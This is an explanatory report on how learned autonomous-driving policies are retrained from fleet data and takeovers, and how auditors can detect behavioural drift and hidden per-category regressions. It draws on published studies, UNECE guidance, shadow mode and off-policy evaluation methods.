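# Auditing Learned Driving Policies That Are Updated After Deployment, and Detecting Drift in Their Behaviour

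## How a learned driving policy changes after release

A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns sensor data, or a description of the scene around a car, into a planned path or control commands. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training on recorded or simulated driving, rather than on rules written by engineers. Car makers and robotaxi operators run these models on public roads, collect data from the cars, retrain the models, and install the new versions through software updates. An update that fixes a known fault can also change how the car behaves in situations nobody checked. Unintended or unnoticed changes of this kind are called behavioural drift.

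If an update introduces a fault, every car that receives the update will have it. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), by the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, warns that unexpected driving after an update may lead to a cluster of crashes with a common cause. Safety statistics that treat failures as random and independent would be unlikely to predict such a cluster.

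### Modules, end-to-end models and the person at the wheel

Engineers usually divide driving into perception, planning and control. Perception locates the car and identifies what surrounds it, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. In a modular system, separate components do these jobs, and engineers can inspect what passes between them, such as a list of detected pedestrians. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, started with many specialised models. One detected pedestrians and another recognised when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

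A modular system can contain a learned policy. *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021) describes such a system at Woven Planet, later Woven by Toyota. A single neural network produced the path from a map and the perception system's output. A thin layer of written rules after the network guaranteed a few behaviours, such as stopping at least a minimum distance before a red light.

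An end-to-end model is a policy that engineers train as one network, from sensor input to planned path or controls. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The network has about 140 million parameters. It takes in images from seven cameras and points from laser scanners, and it outputs 32 candidate paths for the next six seconds, each with a confidence score. The car starts along the highest-scoring path, and the network replans ten times a second. Other branches of the network detect objects and map lanes, so engineers can inspect some intermediate results. However, the planning branch works from the network's shared internal features, so a correct list of detected pedestrians does not explain why the car chose a given path.

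Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the same kind of system. In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European approval, Tesla describes the network as imitating good human driving and argues that "rules-based, deterministic regulations" do not fit it. Waymo, which like Tesla is defending its own product, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks, because even the best models still hallucinate and nobody can press "refresh" on a moving car.

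How the software is built does not determine who is responsible for watching the road. Tesla sells FSD as a Level 2 system on the SAE International scale, which means that the system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and intervenes when necessary. Tesla notes that the level describes how responsibility is meant to be divided, not how capable the technology is. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems likewise leaves responsibility with the driver. A driverless system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work.

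A supervising driver may catch a bad new version's mistakes before they cause harm. Each time the driver takes control (a takeover), the developer also gets a marked example of something that may have gone wrong. An empty robotaxi has no supervising driver, so its operator must find poor driving by other means.

### One update, from the road and back to it

Developers usually update a deployed driving model by finding its mistakes in service, sending them back for relabelling, retraining the model on the corrected data, and redeploying it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this cycle a "data flywheel".

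Updating a driving policy after release begins with logging. In the fleet that Ren and colleagues studied, the car saves 60 seconds of driving at each takeover, 30 from before it and 30 from after. The file holds the sensor data, the model's outputs and what the human then did. Waymo, which has no driver to take over, uses a set of evaluation models called the Critic to search driving logs for interesting or problematic events and grade the quality of the driving (*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving*, 2025).

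Developers then discard broken recordings and label the rest with what the car should have done. The driver's correction is an obvious choice of label, but it is imperfect because people sometimes take over too late or when they don't need to.

Retraining takes place away from the vehicle, and the developer decides how much of the model to alter. Ren and colleagues retrained only the branches that plan paths and select among them, and froze the rest. Without precautions, retraining can damage behaviour that already worked, so developers try to protect it. *DriveFoundry* (2026) mixes a sample of earlier data into each round of corrections to preserve existing abilities. *Lao Siji* (2026), an adaptation of the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, goes further by training the new network, on some samples, to match the plan that the already shipped model would have made.

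The result is a candidate update, which the developer compares with the version in service. An open-loop test compares the candidate's planned path with a recorded one, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, either in simulation or on the road, the candidate's actions change what it encounters next. Waymo (2026) likens open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where traffic moves but doesn't react to you. If a car edges into a junction too early, the oncoming van in a replay carries on as recorded, while in a closed loop it brakes or swerves and the candidate has to cope with that. The ITF cautions that closed-loop simulation inherits the biases of the simulator and of the data behind it.

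Engineers at Woven Planet could run versions side by side in simulation, using the network alone, the network with its rule layer, or both with the motion controller. The company also retrained and evaluated the planner automatically at regular intervals to catch what Niendorf and Agon call "unwanted regressions".

Finally, the developer releases the new version, usually over the air (by wireless download). This has made updates cheap and quick, and *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting tension with automotive safety standards, which prescribe slow and thorough engineering. Owners may get only a brief account of the changes. Tesla released version 14.3.1 of FSD on April 14, 2026, with notes copied on the third-party site Tessie (*Version 2026.2.9.7*, 2026). Tesla listed an upgrade to reinforcement learning (training by reward for good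 outcomes) that brought improvements "in a wide variety of driving scenarios", a 20% faster reaction time, and less of some "minor tailgating behaviors". An owner could infer that the car now keeps a different distance in traffic, but not how different or on which roads.

### Whether the car itself learns

In contrast, talk of learning fleets suggests that a car changes its own software as it drives. Elon Musk encouraged the idea early. "When one car learns something, they all learn it," he said of Tesla's Autopilot, as quoted in Fortune's *How Tesla Autopilot learns* (2015). The ITF goes further and treats self-modification as a property of automated vehicles in general. It says the code may substantially rewrite itself after certification, so that the certificate covers a system that no longer exists. If fleets worked this way, an audit of a released version would be out of date almost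 at once.

Public descriptions of deployed fleets, up to 2026, suggest that developers update them in batches. The Chinese production model is a fixed network on the car, which engineers retrain offline. Tesla ships numbered versions. Baidu retrains periodically, according to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026). Regulators have mostly assumed the same approach. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the international forum on vehicle rules. In 2021 an expert from the European suppliers' association CLEPA said regulation still had to address continuous learning on individual vehicles, according to UNECE's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). A year later, an expert from the International Telecommunication Union stressed that AI software would need to be frozen and tested before deployment,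 and the car makers' representative agreed that a new version of approved AI software needs approval first, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

Two entries in the *Survey*, "federated learning" with asynchronous updates at XPeng and "continuous learning" at Huawei, complicate the claim that fleets learn in batches. Federated learning means training copies of a model in several places and merging the results, so that not all the raw data has to be sent to one place. The *Survey* connects XPeng's use of it with combining data across regions, which is compatible with ordinary releases. Huawei's practice comes with rollback and "gray release", in which a new version goes to a small part of the fleet first, and both require distinct versions. Neither entry shows a customer's car driving on weights that it changed by itself, but the *Survey* also faults both companies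 for limited transparency. That claim about batches therefore depends on what companies choose to publish, and may turn out to be wrong.

Batch updating makes auditing easier because the old and new versions are distinct, and neither changes while the auditor examines it. Gray release complicates this a little, because for days or weeks two cars of the same model may be running different policies.

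### Why a change in weights is hard to read

If the minimum stopping distance before a red light is a number in a written rule and an engineer changes it, anyone who compares the old and new files can see the change and look up which parts of the program use that number. In a large program, the change can still have unexpected effects, but the comparison shows where to start looking. When a developer retrains a network, comparing the old and new versions shows millions of slightly different numbers, none of which is labelled with a behaviour.

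Suppose drivers keep taking over at unprotected left turns, where the car must cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow, because the car hesitates too long. The developer collects these takeovers, adds recordings of people who turned smoothly, and retrains the policy. The retrained policy accepts reasonable gaps in traffic, and the complaints stop. But in many of the added recordings, the driver kept rolling through the turn while a pedestrian was approaching the crossing on the far side. The same branch of the network plans left turns and all other driving, so after the update the car also brakes later for pedestrians on straight streets. Nobody asked for this change, and the developer's description of the update, "improved unprotected left turns", is true but doesn't mention it.

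Niendorf and Agon's early planner crossed lane boundaries in turns. They suspected that the training data contained too few turns, so they followed ordinary practice and added a set of turning examples, which they report fixed the problem. They made adding examples their standard remedy for other weaknesses.

Retraining can change a component's behaviour even if the component's own weights are frozen. *Lao Siji* describes a
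system whose developers froze the output branches that do not plan the path, including the one that estimates the position of the vehicle ahead. These branches can still produce different outputs because they take as input internal features that retraining has altered. Other software in the car relies on the estimate of the vehicle ahead, so the developers added a training term that ties the frozen branches' outputs to the shipped model's.

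A modular design reduces how much an auditor has to check after an update, but some checking is still needed. If only the planner changed, the auditor can confirm that pedestrian detection did not. A rule layer like Woven Planet's preserves a behaviour through any number of retrainings, but only if someone has written a rule for it. Such a rule is easy to write for stopping before a red light, but much harder for braking early enough when a person might step off the kerb.

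The auditor can then only test what the policy does, so the choice of tests determines which problems can be found. In the invented case, the candidate would easily pass a suite of left-turn tests. Woven Planet measured behaviour in specific situations and also ran general metrics over a wide range of driving. These broader metrics might catch the pedestrian problem, but an average over thousands of scenes can hide it. Running each scene once may also be insufficient because, as the ITF notes, machine-learning systems may behave differently even when they receive the same sensor inputs.

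### Three changes that share the name "drift"

Input drift occurs when the world changes but the policy does not, as with roadworks, snow, a new kind of scooter or an ageing camera lens. Nouri and colleagues give it as the reason for monitoring and improving learned systems for as long as they operate. Behavioural drift is a change in what the car does in comparable situations, such as the later braking in the invented case. The people supervising the car can change too. Drivers may grow used to a system and watch it less closely, or learn which junctions it handles badly and take over early.

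That last kind is the least documented. Tesla maintains that FSD does not make drivers complacent during manoeuvres the system starts itself. Its evidence is that over 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check, such as looking at a mirror or side window, before the car crossed the lane line. The figure comes from the company's engineering vehicles in Europe, and a single pooled percentage cannot show whether ordinary owners check less in their second year than in their first month.

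Changes in driving conditions, in the software and in drivers' behaviour are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect on the data. Suppose takeovers near pedestrian crossings double in November. The cause could be darker evenings, an October update that brakes later, or a widely shared video that has made owners nervous. More training data from dark evenings would help in the first case, while the second may require returning to the previous version. In the third, the software may need no repair, but the extra takeovers will still enter the next round of training data and could alter the policy.

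### What an audit has to establish

An audit of an update lets someone other than the developer, such as an approval authority, a crash investigator or an independent laboratory, establish what changed, why it changed, what evidence the developer based the release on, and which cars received it.

In the hypothetical case, the auditor would need to find both the later braking and the better turns. The added recordings caused these changes, so the auditor also needs a record of which data went into the retraining and what target each clip carried. The evidence is the set of comparisons between the candidate and the version in service, including the tests on which the candidate did worse. A list of which version was installed on each car, and when, would let an investigator identify the software that was driving during a collision at a crossing.

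According to a 2025 proposal to the UNECE forum, approval authorities and the technical services that test for them lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. In UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, the forum's working group on AI has since listed insufficient documentation and traceability among the risks present throughout a system's life.

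UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, which the forum adopted as guidance in June 2024, recommends that software updates to AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. An engineer can often judge whether a change to a written rule is significant by reading it, but for a retrained network somebody has to measure the behaviour of both versions first. In the invented case, that means testing how the car brakes for pedestrians after an update that was meant to change left turns.

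## Training on drivers' takeovers: a study with production cars in China

Nobody can tell from a network's weights how its behaviour has changed, so the data behind an update are often the best clue. In cars with a supervising driver, some of the most informative data come from takeovers. Ren and colleagues describe an update based on takeovers in unusual detail. They started with the end-to-end model already running on production cars in three Chinese cities, retrained it on 11,162 recorded takeovers, and compared the result with the version in service. One of the two corresponding authors has an address at the car maker Changan, so the study is partly a company's test of its own product.

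They cite *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (Haohan Yang and colleagues, 2026) for the idea that takeovers give a model feedback from its own driving. That paper, published in Nature Communications, shares an author with their study.

Drivers and safety testers took over most often because of problems with navigation, such as a missed right turn (35.8% of the raw recordings), lane changes (33.5%) and obstacle avoidance (22.3%). The rest involved braking, traffic lights and other problems. In one recording the car left too little room for a sanitation worker who had entered its path, and in another it was heading for the kerb on a tightly curved ramp.

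### Why the recorded path is a poor target

For each moment of a recording, a planning network plans a path from the scene, and training adjusts its weights to bring that plan closer to a target path, the one the car followed over the next six seconds. This works well if a good driver was at the wheel throughout. In the seconds before a takeover, however, the target path is partly the model's driving and partly the human's.

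Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the car should start slowing at second 26 of the recording, but it keeps going until the human brakes at second 30. The target path for second 26 then contains four seconds of driving towards the pedestrian, followed by two seconds of hard braking. Direct imitation, the simplest way to use takeovers, trains a network to copy such paths without correcting them, so the network learns to brake four seconds late.

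Drivers also take over when the car's plan was fine. Training the policy to copy the driver in those cases discourages a sound manoeuvre. The car logs the takeover and what the driver did next, but not whether the driver needed to act.

### Building a better target

Ren and colleagues generate many alternative paths for each moment, train a second network to score them, and use the highest-scoring one as the target where the recorded path looks doubtful.

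Some of the alternatives are the driver's own correction, moved earlier. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the shifted path is

p(s + Δ) − p(Δ), with Δ = 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds.

The method takes the stretch of recorded path that begins Δ seconds later and slides it back to where the car is now, so that the correction starts Δ seconds sooner. If the shifted path's starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees, the method rejects it and substitutes a random variant of the recorded path. The shifted paths are only proposals, and the method does not shift the surrounding traffic with them. In two of the study's four illustrated cases, some of the shifted paths ran off the road.

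The other alternatives come from the deployed model, which produces 32 plans at each moment. The researchers added three random variants of each plan by stretching or squeezing its path lengthwise and sideways. These give the scoring network sensible options when the takeover was unnecessary or the shifted correction doesn't fit. Including the recorded path, there are 134 candidates in total.

The scoring network reads the driving model's internal features for the scene and gives every candidate a score. Its training minimises the sum of two losses, which are measures of error. The first rewards agreement with the recording:

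L₁ = − mean of w · log( exp(s_near) / Σ exp(s_i) )

Here s_i is the score of candidate i, and s_near is the score of the candidate closest to the recorded path. The candidates exclude the recorded path, since picking it would be trivial. L₁ is small when the closest candidate scores much higher than the rest. The weight w is 1 for ordinary driving and for human driving after a takeover, but 0.1 for the six seconds before a takeover, when the recording is a less reliable guide.

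The second loss applies only to those six seconds, and it pushes the score of the recorded path down:

L₂ = mean of log( 1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt) ), where s_alt = log( mean of exp(s_i) )

Here s_rec is the recorded path's score, and s_alt is a kind of average over the alternatives' scores. The loss is about 2.1 if the recorded path scores two points above that average, and about 0.13 if it scores two points below. Ren and colleagues call this "unpaired" preference learning because it does not require any particular alternative to have been better. The car never drove the alternatives, so nobody knows how they would have ended. The loss rests only on the assumption that a path leading to a takeover was probably worse than the typical option, even when the takeover was needless.

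The researchers then use the trained scoring network to revise the targets. The highest-scoring candidate replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if its score is more than 0.1 higher. In a sample of training batches, this rule replaced about 34% of the targets before takeovers. When the researchers dropped the six-second window and the 0.1 margin, the share rose to about 78%, and the success rate in simulation fell from 81.39% to 79.36%.

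Finally, they retrained the branches of the driving model that plan and select paths. The scoring network stays in the data centre, so an auditor who received only the released model would not see the component that chose a third of the targets at the most critical moments. This is a reason for records of training data to include how each target was produced.

The scoring network also makes mistakes. On 15,202 frames of expert driving without takeovers, it picked the candidate closest to the expert's path 12% of the time, against less than 1% for random choice. Its picks lay on average 1.56 metres from the expert's path over six seconds, while the best available candidates lay 0.33 metres away. Driving without takeovers is also the easier case. The method relies on the scores for the period before a takeover, when there is no expert path to check them against.

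### Results on reconstructed scenes

To test the retrained model, Ren and colleagues rebuilt 596 takeover scenes that they had kept out of training. They used 4D Gaussian splatting, which turns recorded camera and laser data into a moving three-dimensional scene. When the model steers the car off its recorded path, the simulator can render what the car's sensors would have picked up from the new position. A run succeeds if it passes automated checks, including that the model produces a valid path and the car does not hit moving objects, fixed obstacles or kerbs. Hardware problems spoiled a few runs, which left 587 scenes for the main comparison.

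The version in service succeeded in 70.87% of the scenes, direct imitation in 75.30%, and the full method in 81.60%. In one scene, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The version in service braked at no more than about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier, at up to 3.8 metres per second squared, and almost stopped.

The early corrections seem to contribute much of the gain. On a slightly different set of 594 scenes, the success rate was 75.25% with only one shifted correction per moment, 75.93% with three, and 81.48% with all five. The random variants had a less consistent effect. The success rate was 73.23% without them, 81.48% with three per plan, and 78.62% with five. A release note would probably not mention a change from three variants to five, but a net 17 fewer scenes succeeded after it. The configuration that Ren and colleagues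 present as their method is also the best of those they report on these scenes, so its success rate may slightly overstate its performance.

### Better overall, worse at cut-ins

Converting the published percentages into whole numbers of scenes makes it easier to see where each update gained and lost. The table below includes trajectory optimisation, an older approach that adjusts the recorded path according to fixed penalties and constraints.

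| Scenes passed | Total scenes | Version in service | Direct imitation | Trajectory optimisation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in (a vehicle moves into the car's lane) | 245 | 213 | 208 | 200 | 227 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 134 | 146 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 48 | 47 |
| Bypass (passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic) | 49 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 25 |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 34 |
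| All | 587 | 416 | 442 | 422 | 479 |

If the developer had stopped at direct imitation and released that update, it would have passed 26 more scenes than the version in service, and the developer could truthfully have called it safer in difficult traffic. But its success rate would have fallen slightly in two categories, from 86.94% to 84.90% for cut-ins and from 40.82% to 38.78% for bypasses. The trade-off was starker with trajectory optimisation, which passed 13 more scenes with oncoming traffic and 13 fewer cut-ins, changes hidden by its small overall improvement. Ren and colleagues compared five alternatives to their full method, and each made performance worse in at least one category.

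An auditor should weigh these losses by their size. The two-point fall in bypasses is a single scene out of 49. In borderline scenes, braking a fraction of a second later decides whether the car clips a parked van or misses it, so almost any retraining will change a few of these results for better or worse. Even if the update had changed nothing that matters, an auditor would expect to see one extra failure about half the time, so it is no reason to block a release. But 49 scenes are too few to rule out a real decline of several points, so the auditor can't declare bypasses safe either.

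The cut-in result is harder to judge, because the published rates give a net loss of five scenes but are compatible with anything from 5 to 37 new failures. Suppose direct imitation failed five scenes that the version in service had passed, and repaired none. If new failures and repairs were equally likely, all five changes would be failures only once in 32 times, so this would deserve a serious look. If it instead failed 25 and repaired 20, chance alone would produce at least 25 failures among the 45 changes more than a quarter of the time, and the important finding would be that the update had changed the outcome in 45 scenes.

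Even the full method, which improved every category, could in principle have caused failures in as many as 104 scenes that the version in service passed. The true number is surely much lower, but an auditor can't work it out from the table. To count the negative flips (scenes that the old version passed and the new one fails) and see what they have in common, the auditor needs each scene's result under both versions.

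### What the test scenes leave out

All 587 scenes in the closed-loop benchmark come from takeovers, so they are hard by design and do not test ordinary driving. The version in service failed 29% of them, but that figure does not measure how often it fails on an ordinary drive. A model that had learned to brake hard whenever someone stood near the kerb would avoid many collisions in these scenes, but on a normal shopping street it would stop constantly and risk rear-end crashes. The gains in unprotected left turns, from 20 scenes to 34, therefore raise the same doubt as the invented left-turn update described earlier.

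The simulator also replays the other traffic as recorded. If the car under test brakes two seconds earlier than in the recording, the vehicle behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. In other scenes the replay may understate the danger, because a real driver might have responded to an early swerve by swerving too. The results for cut-ins are probably the least certain, because cut-ins depend heavily on how two drivers respond to each other.

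Ren and colleagues suggest that developers could deliver such updates to production cars over the air. But their evidence for the retrained model comes from simulation, so it would take road tests to show that the improvement holds in real driving.

### Replacing the driver, or checking the driver

A program can replace imperfect human drivers. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained an end-to-end model in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and used a rule-based program called PDM-Lite in place of the human driver. PDM-Lite gets the exact position of every road user from the simulator, so it makes no perception errors. PDM-Lite took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision, or when its steering differed from the model's by more than a fixed threshold.

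Training alternated between imitation and preference optimisation. In the imitation steps, the model learned to copy the expert's actions on a mix of takeovers and the original training data. Preference optimisation raises the probability of the expert's action relative to the action the model ranked highest, and has no further effect once the two are the same. Liu and colleagues argue that the model needs both methods, because imitation makes the right action more likely without suppressing the wrong one.

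Their results fit this explanation. Before this training, the model completed 25.35% of 220 test routes on time and without violations. After one round, imitation alone raised this to 29.82%, preference optimisation alone to 33.18%, and the combination to 34.88%. The rate reached 40.83% after four rounds and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the underlying model, which detects traffic lights but not their colour.

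The model's error in open-loop tests grew slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, even though its driving improved substantially. An auditor who relied on those tests would have concluded that its driving had become slightly worse.

PDM-Lite applies the same rules every time, so *TakeAD* shows what takeovers can achieve when the corrections are consistent. It does not show how well the method works when drivers react late or get nervous. *CoReVLA* (2025) describes an intermediate option in which real people take over in an immersive simulator.

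Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DTCCL*, kept the human drivers and checked their takeovers afterwards. They worked with self-driving buses on fixed urban routes and found that many takeovers were casual and unrelated to the quality of the driving policy. To filter these out, they reconstructed each takeover in simulation, let the policy drive through it again, and kept only the 756 cases in which the policy consistently failed. This removes many needless takeovers, but it probably also discards some justified ones that the simulation didn't reproduce accurately enough.

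Yang and colleagues generated safe variants of each remaining case, for example by slightly changing the bus's position or speed, and unsafe ones, for example by inserting a slow vehicle ahead. They then trained the network to represent the safe variants much like the original scene and the unsafe ones differently. An extra term in the loss kept the new policy close to the old one. Under their release rule, a new policy goes onto the buses only if it passes checks on both ordinary driving and past takeovers, and otherwise the old one stays.

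On more than 2,500 past takeover scenes, the original policy scored 44.56 overall, direct imitation 51.53 and the full method 69.66. The paper's abstract reports a 48.6% improvement over direct retraining, but these scores give an improvement of 35% over direct imitation and 56% over the original policy. A reviewer would want this discrepancy explained before relying on the 48.6% figure.

The same results show more clearly than the cut-ins do that an overall score can hide a decline in one part of the driving. When Yang and colleagues tried imitation with the safe variants added but without the contrast between safe and unsafe scenes, the overall score rose from 44.56 to 51.23, but compliance with the drivable area fell from 98.64% to 92.22%. If that percentage is a share of scenes, the bus left the permitted part of the road in around 160 more of them, which is far too many to put down to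 a few borderline cases. A release check based only on the overall score would have approved this policy.

### How feedback can cause drift

Takeovers show a developer where drivers were unhappy, but more training data does not always make a self-driving policy better, as *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* warned in 2023. There are several ways that feedback from takeovers can itself push behaviour in a direction that nobody chose.

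A model trained on late takeovers can learn to react late, as in the pedestrian example. The evidence for this is good but indirect. Ren and colleagues' model improved when they offered it earlier corrections, and Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found something similar in CARLA. Before planning a path, their model writes a short statement of what it should do. They had no correct driving action to copy for the second before each takeover, so for that second they trained only the statement, with warnings such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". The average time to collision, meaning how long the car would take to hit a road user ahead if neither changed speed, rose from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. Neither experiment measured how many takeovers were late, or how much later a car brakes after copying them.

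Guessing what the driver would have done at another moment has its own risks. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), people used a game controller to supervise a learning car in a simulator. Each time a person intervened, the method treated the same correction as right for the next few moments of the car's predicted path. Trained this way, the car succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method after the same amount of driving. But the benefit peaked when the researchers extended each correction over four time steps, or 0.4 seconds, and then declined.

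Cai and colleagues derive a bound that explains the peak. The gap in performance between the human and the trained policy is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε is the error left after training, δ_pref measures how wrong the borrowed corrections are, and δ_dist measures how far the training situations differ from those the car actually meets. Extending the correction further covers more of the dangerous situations, which lowers δ_dist, but the correction fits them less well, which raises δ_pref. Ren and colleagues move corrections backwards in time instead of forwards, but they face much the same trade-off. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume an expert who always knows the best action and carries it out accurately.

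That assumption matters most for needless takeovers. If drivers regularly brake for a merging lorry that the car would have handled well, imitating them will make the car more timid around lorries. Yang and colleagues' replays show that needless takeovers are common on their buses, but nobody in these studies measured the effect by training one model with them and one without. By contrast, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, treat human intervention as an "authoritative supervisory signal". Their system, which they tested in CARLA, also replaces the policy while it is operating. In a real car, such a system could learn a driver's bad habit without any release for an auditor to examine.

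The proportion of takeovers in the training data also matters. A model trained on too many of these emergencies drives worse overall, even when a rule-based expert supplies every correction. Gao and colleagues varied the share of training samples that came from takeovers and the second before them. The driving score was highest at 20%, fell gradually as the share rose, and was lowest when they trained on takeover data alone.

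The remaining danger comes from driving that nobody corrected. Ren and colleagues' method treats the last six seconds before a takeover as doubtful and keeps the 24 seconds before those, also driven by the old version, as normal driving for the new version to copy. The training treats the lack of an earlier takeover as approval, but the driver may have disliked the driving without bothering to intervene, or may not have been paying attention.

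If the car passes cyclists with 20 centimetres less room than a careful driver would leave, hardly any drivers will take over. Each uncorrected pass becomes a training example for the next version, whose own passes then become examples for the one after that. The habit can persist through any number of updates, and it could get worse if drivers get used to it and tolerate a little less room each year. None of these studies tested this argument. Testing it would require several successive updates and a measurement that does not depend on takeovers, such as the distance to cyclists.

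Keeping uncorrected driving in the training data helps preserve what the car already does well, but it matters where that driving comes from. Gao and colleagues mixed their takeovers with recordings of the expert program, so each round of training pulled the model back towards an outside standard. In Ren and colleagues' method, much of the ordinary driving comes from the version being replaced. Adding new recordings of careful human drivers would give the model a standard that doesn't shift with its own habits, although somebody would still have to decide which drivers count as careful.

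## Auditing a single version from logs, chosen tests and explanations

Takeovers provide little evidence about driving that nobody corrected, so an auditor needs other data to judge how one version drives overall. Logs of ordinary driving are plentiful, but they usually record a human driver or the version that the candidate would replace. Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use data gathered under one policy to estimate how a new one would perform.

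### Reweighting another driver's logs

If the candidate would do something twice as often as the logged driver did, the auditor can count each logged instance of it twice. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, build on a standard version of this idea, importance weighting. Each moment of driving consists of a situation s, an action a and a reward r, which for driving can be a penalty for leaving the road or hitting something. The weight of a logged moment is

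w(s, a) = d_new(s, a) / d_log(s, a)

where d_new is how often the candidate would be in situation s and take action a, and d_log is how often the logged driver did so. The candidate's estimated performance is then

J ≈ (1/n) · Σ over drives Σ over steps γᵗ · w(s_t, a_t) · r_t

where n is the number of logged drives and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An invented example with one decision per drive shows how this works and how it fails. In 1,000 logged approaches to a pedestrian standing near the kerb, human drivers slowed down 990 times and held their speed 10 times. The candidate would slow down half the time. Suppose slowing never leads to a near miss and holding speed leads to one in 20% of cases. The candidate's true near-miss rate is then 10%. The weight is about 0.5 for slowing and 50 for holding speed. If two of the 10 approaches in which the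 driver held speed ended in a near miss, the estimate is 2 × 50 / 1,000, or 10%, which is correct.

But the estimate depends entirely on those ten approaches. About one time in nine, none of them would include a near miss, and the estimate would be zero. About one time in eight, four or more would, and the estimate would be at least double the true rate.

A longer log would reduce this error only if some drivers held their speed. If none did, the weight for holding speed has a zero in the denominator and the remaining approaches contain no near misses, so the estimate is 0% however long the log is. Li and colleagues call situations and actions that are common for the candidate but rare in the log "audit blind spots".

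Most updates probably leave most driving unchanged, so most weights would be close to 1. The blind spots are then likely to be in the driving that did change, which is what the auditor wants to know about.

### Shadow mode

Developers can collect logs that include the candidate's own choices by running it in shadow mode. The car runs both the candidate and the version in service on the same live sensor data. The version in service drives. The candidate also plans a path at every moment, but the car only records it. When the two plans differ by more than a set amount, the car saves the recording, and engineers examine both plans.

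This tests the candidate on real roads without adding risk from its driving decisions. It can reveal software faults, slow computation and unusual scenes missing from the developer's test suite, and it shows where the two versions disagree.

However, it can't show what would have followed from an action the candidate never took. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian on a crossing. The version in service starts braking 40 metres away, at 3 metres per second squared. The candidate would wait until the car was 25 metres away. By then the version in service has already slowed the car to about 37 km/h, so the candidate needs to brake at only about 2 metres per second squared to stop, and its plan looks comfortable. If the candidate had been driving, the car would still have been doing 50 km/h at 25 metres and would have had to brake at nearly 4 metres per second squared.

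The two versions disagree in the recording between 40 and 25 metres, and a careful engineer might notice. But the version in service is driving, so the car keeps ending up where the candidate would not have taken it, and the candidate's mistakes never build on each other. Other people also respond to the version in service, so the pedestrian who walked on because the car was slowing might have jumped back if the candidate had been driving.

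Shadow mode shows what the candidate would do in the situations that the version in service reaches, but not which situations the candidate would reach by itself. In the weighting formula, d_new depends on both. Shadow mode is therefore an open-loop test on live input, with the weakness that *TakeAD* exposed, where the measured path error rose slightly while the driving improved.

### Choosing test runs to fill the gaps

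Someone has to let a car, real or simulated, do what the logged driver didn't. Li and colleagues propose a method called CAD for choosing these extra runs, or probes, when the auditor can afford only a few. It selects probes that reduce the mismatch

Ψ = Σ d_new(s, a)² / q(s, a)

where q is how often each combination of situation and action occurs in the logs and probes together. Ψ equals 1 when the combined data match the candidate's driving exactly, and it grows without limit when the data leave out something the candidate does. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times Ψ divided by the number of drives.

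In the pedestrian example, Ψ is about 25 with the logs alone, and the typical error is about 6 percentage points. Running the candidate 100 times would add 50 approaches at constant speed, lowering Ψ to about 4.9 and the typical error to 2.6 points. Making the test car hold its speed in all 100 runs would lower Ψ to about 2.8 and the error to about 1.9 points. This helps more because the logs already contain many approaches in which the car slows.

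Situations are harder to arrange in real driving, because a car can reach a skid or a half-finished lane change only through a sequence of actions. CAD therefore considers only patterns of driving that are possible given how situations lead to one another. It first estimates these transitions from the logs and uses them to predict which situations the candidate would reach. It then computes a probe policy, a temporary driving policy used only to reach poorly covered situations. After each batch of probes, it updates its estimates and computes a new probe policy, usually for three rounds in all. Finally, it applies the weighting formula to all the logs and probes.

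In a toy problem, adding five chosen test runs (probes) to 100 logged runs cut the typical error in estimating the target policy's score from about 3.0 to about 0.3. The true score was 3.016, so the error without probes was nearly as large as the score. The problem used a grid of 15 squares, and the policy that produced the logs rarely reached the far side of a wall, where the goal was.

### The driving experiment

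Li and colleagues then tested CAD in Waymax, a driving simulator, with recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The logs came from human drivers, but the audited policy was a separate model trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. It was scored by a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. Each run lasted up to eight seconds and used a scenario the policy had not been trained on.

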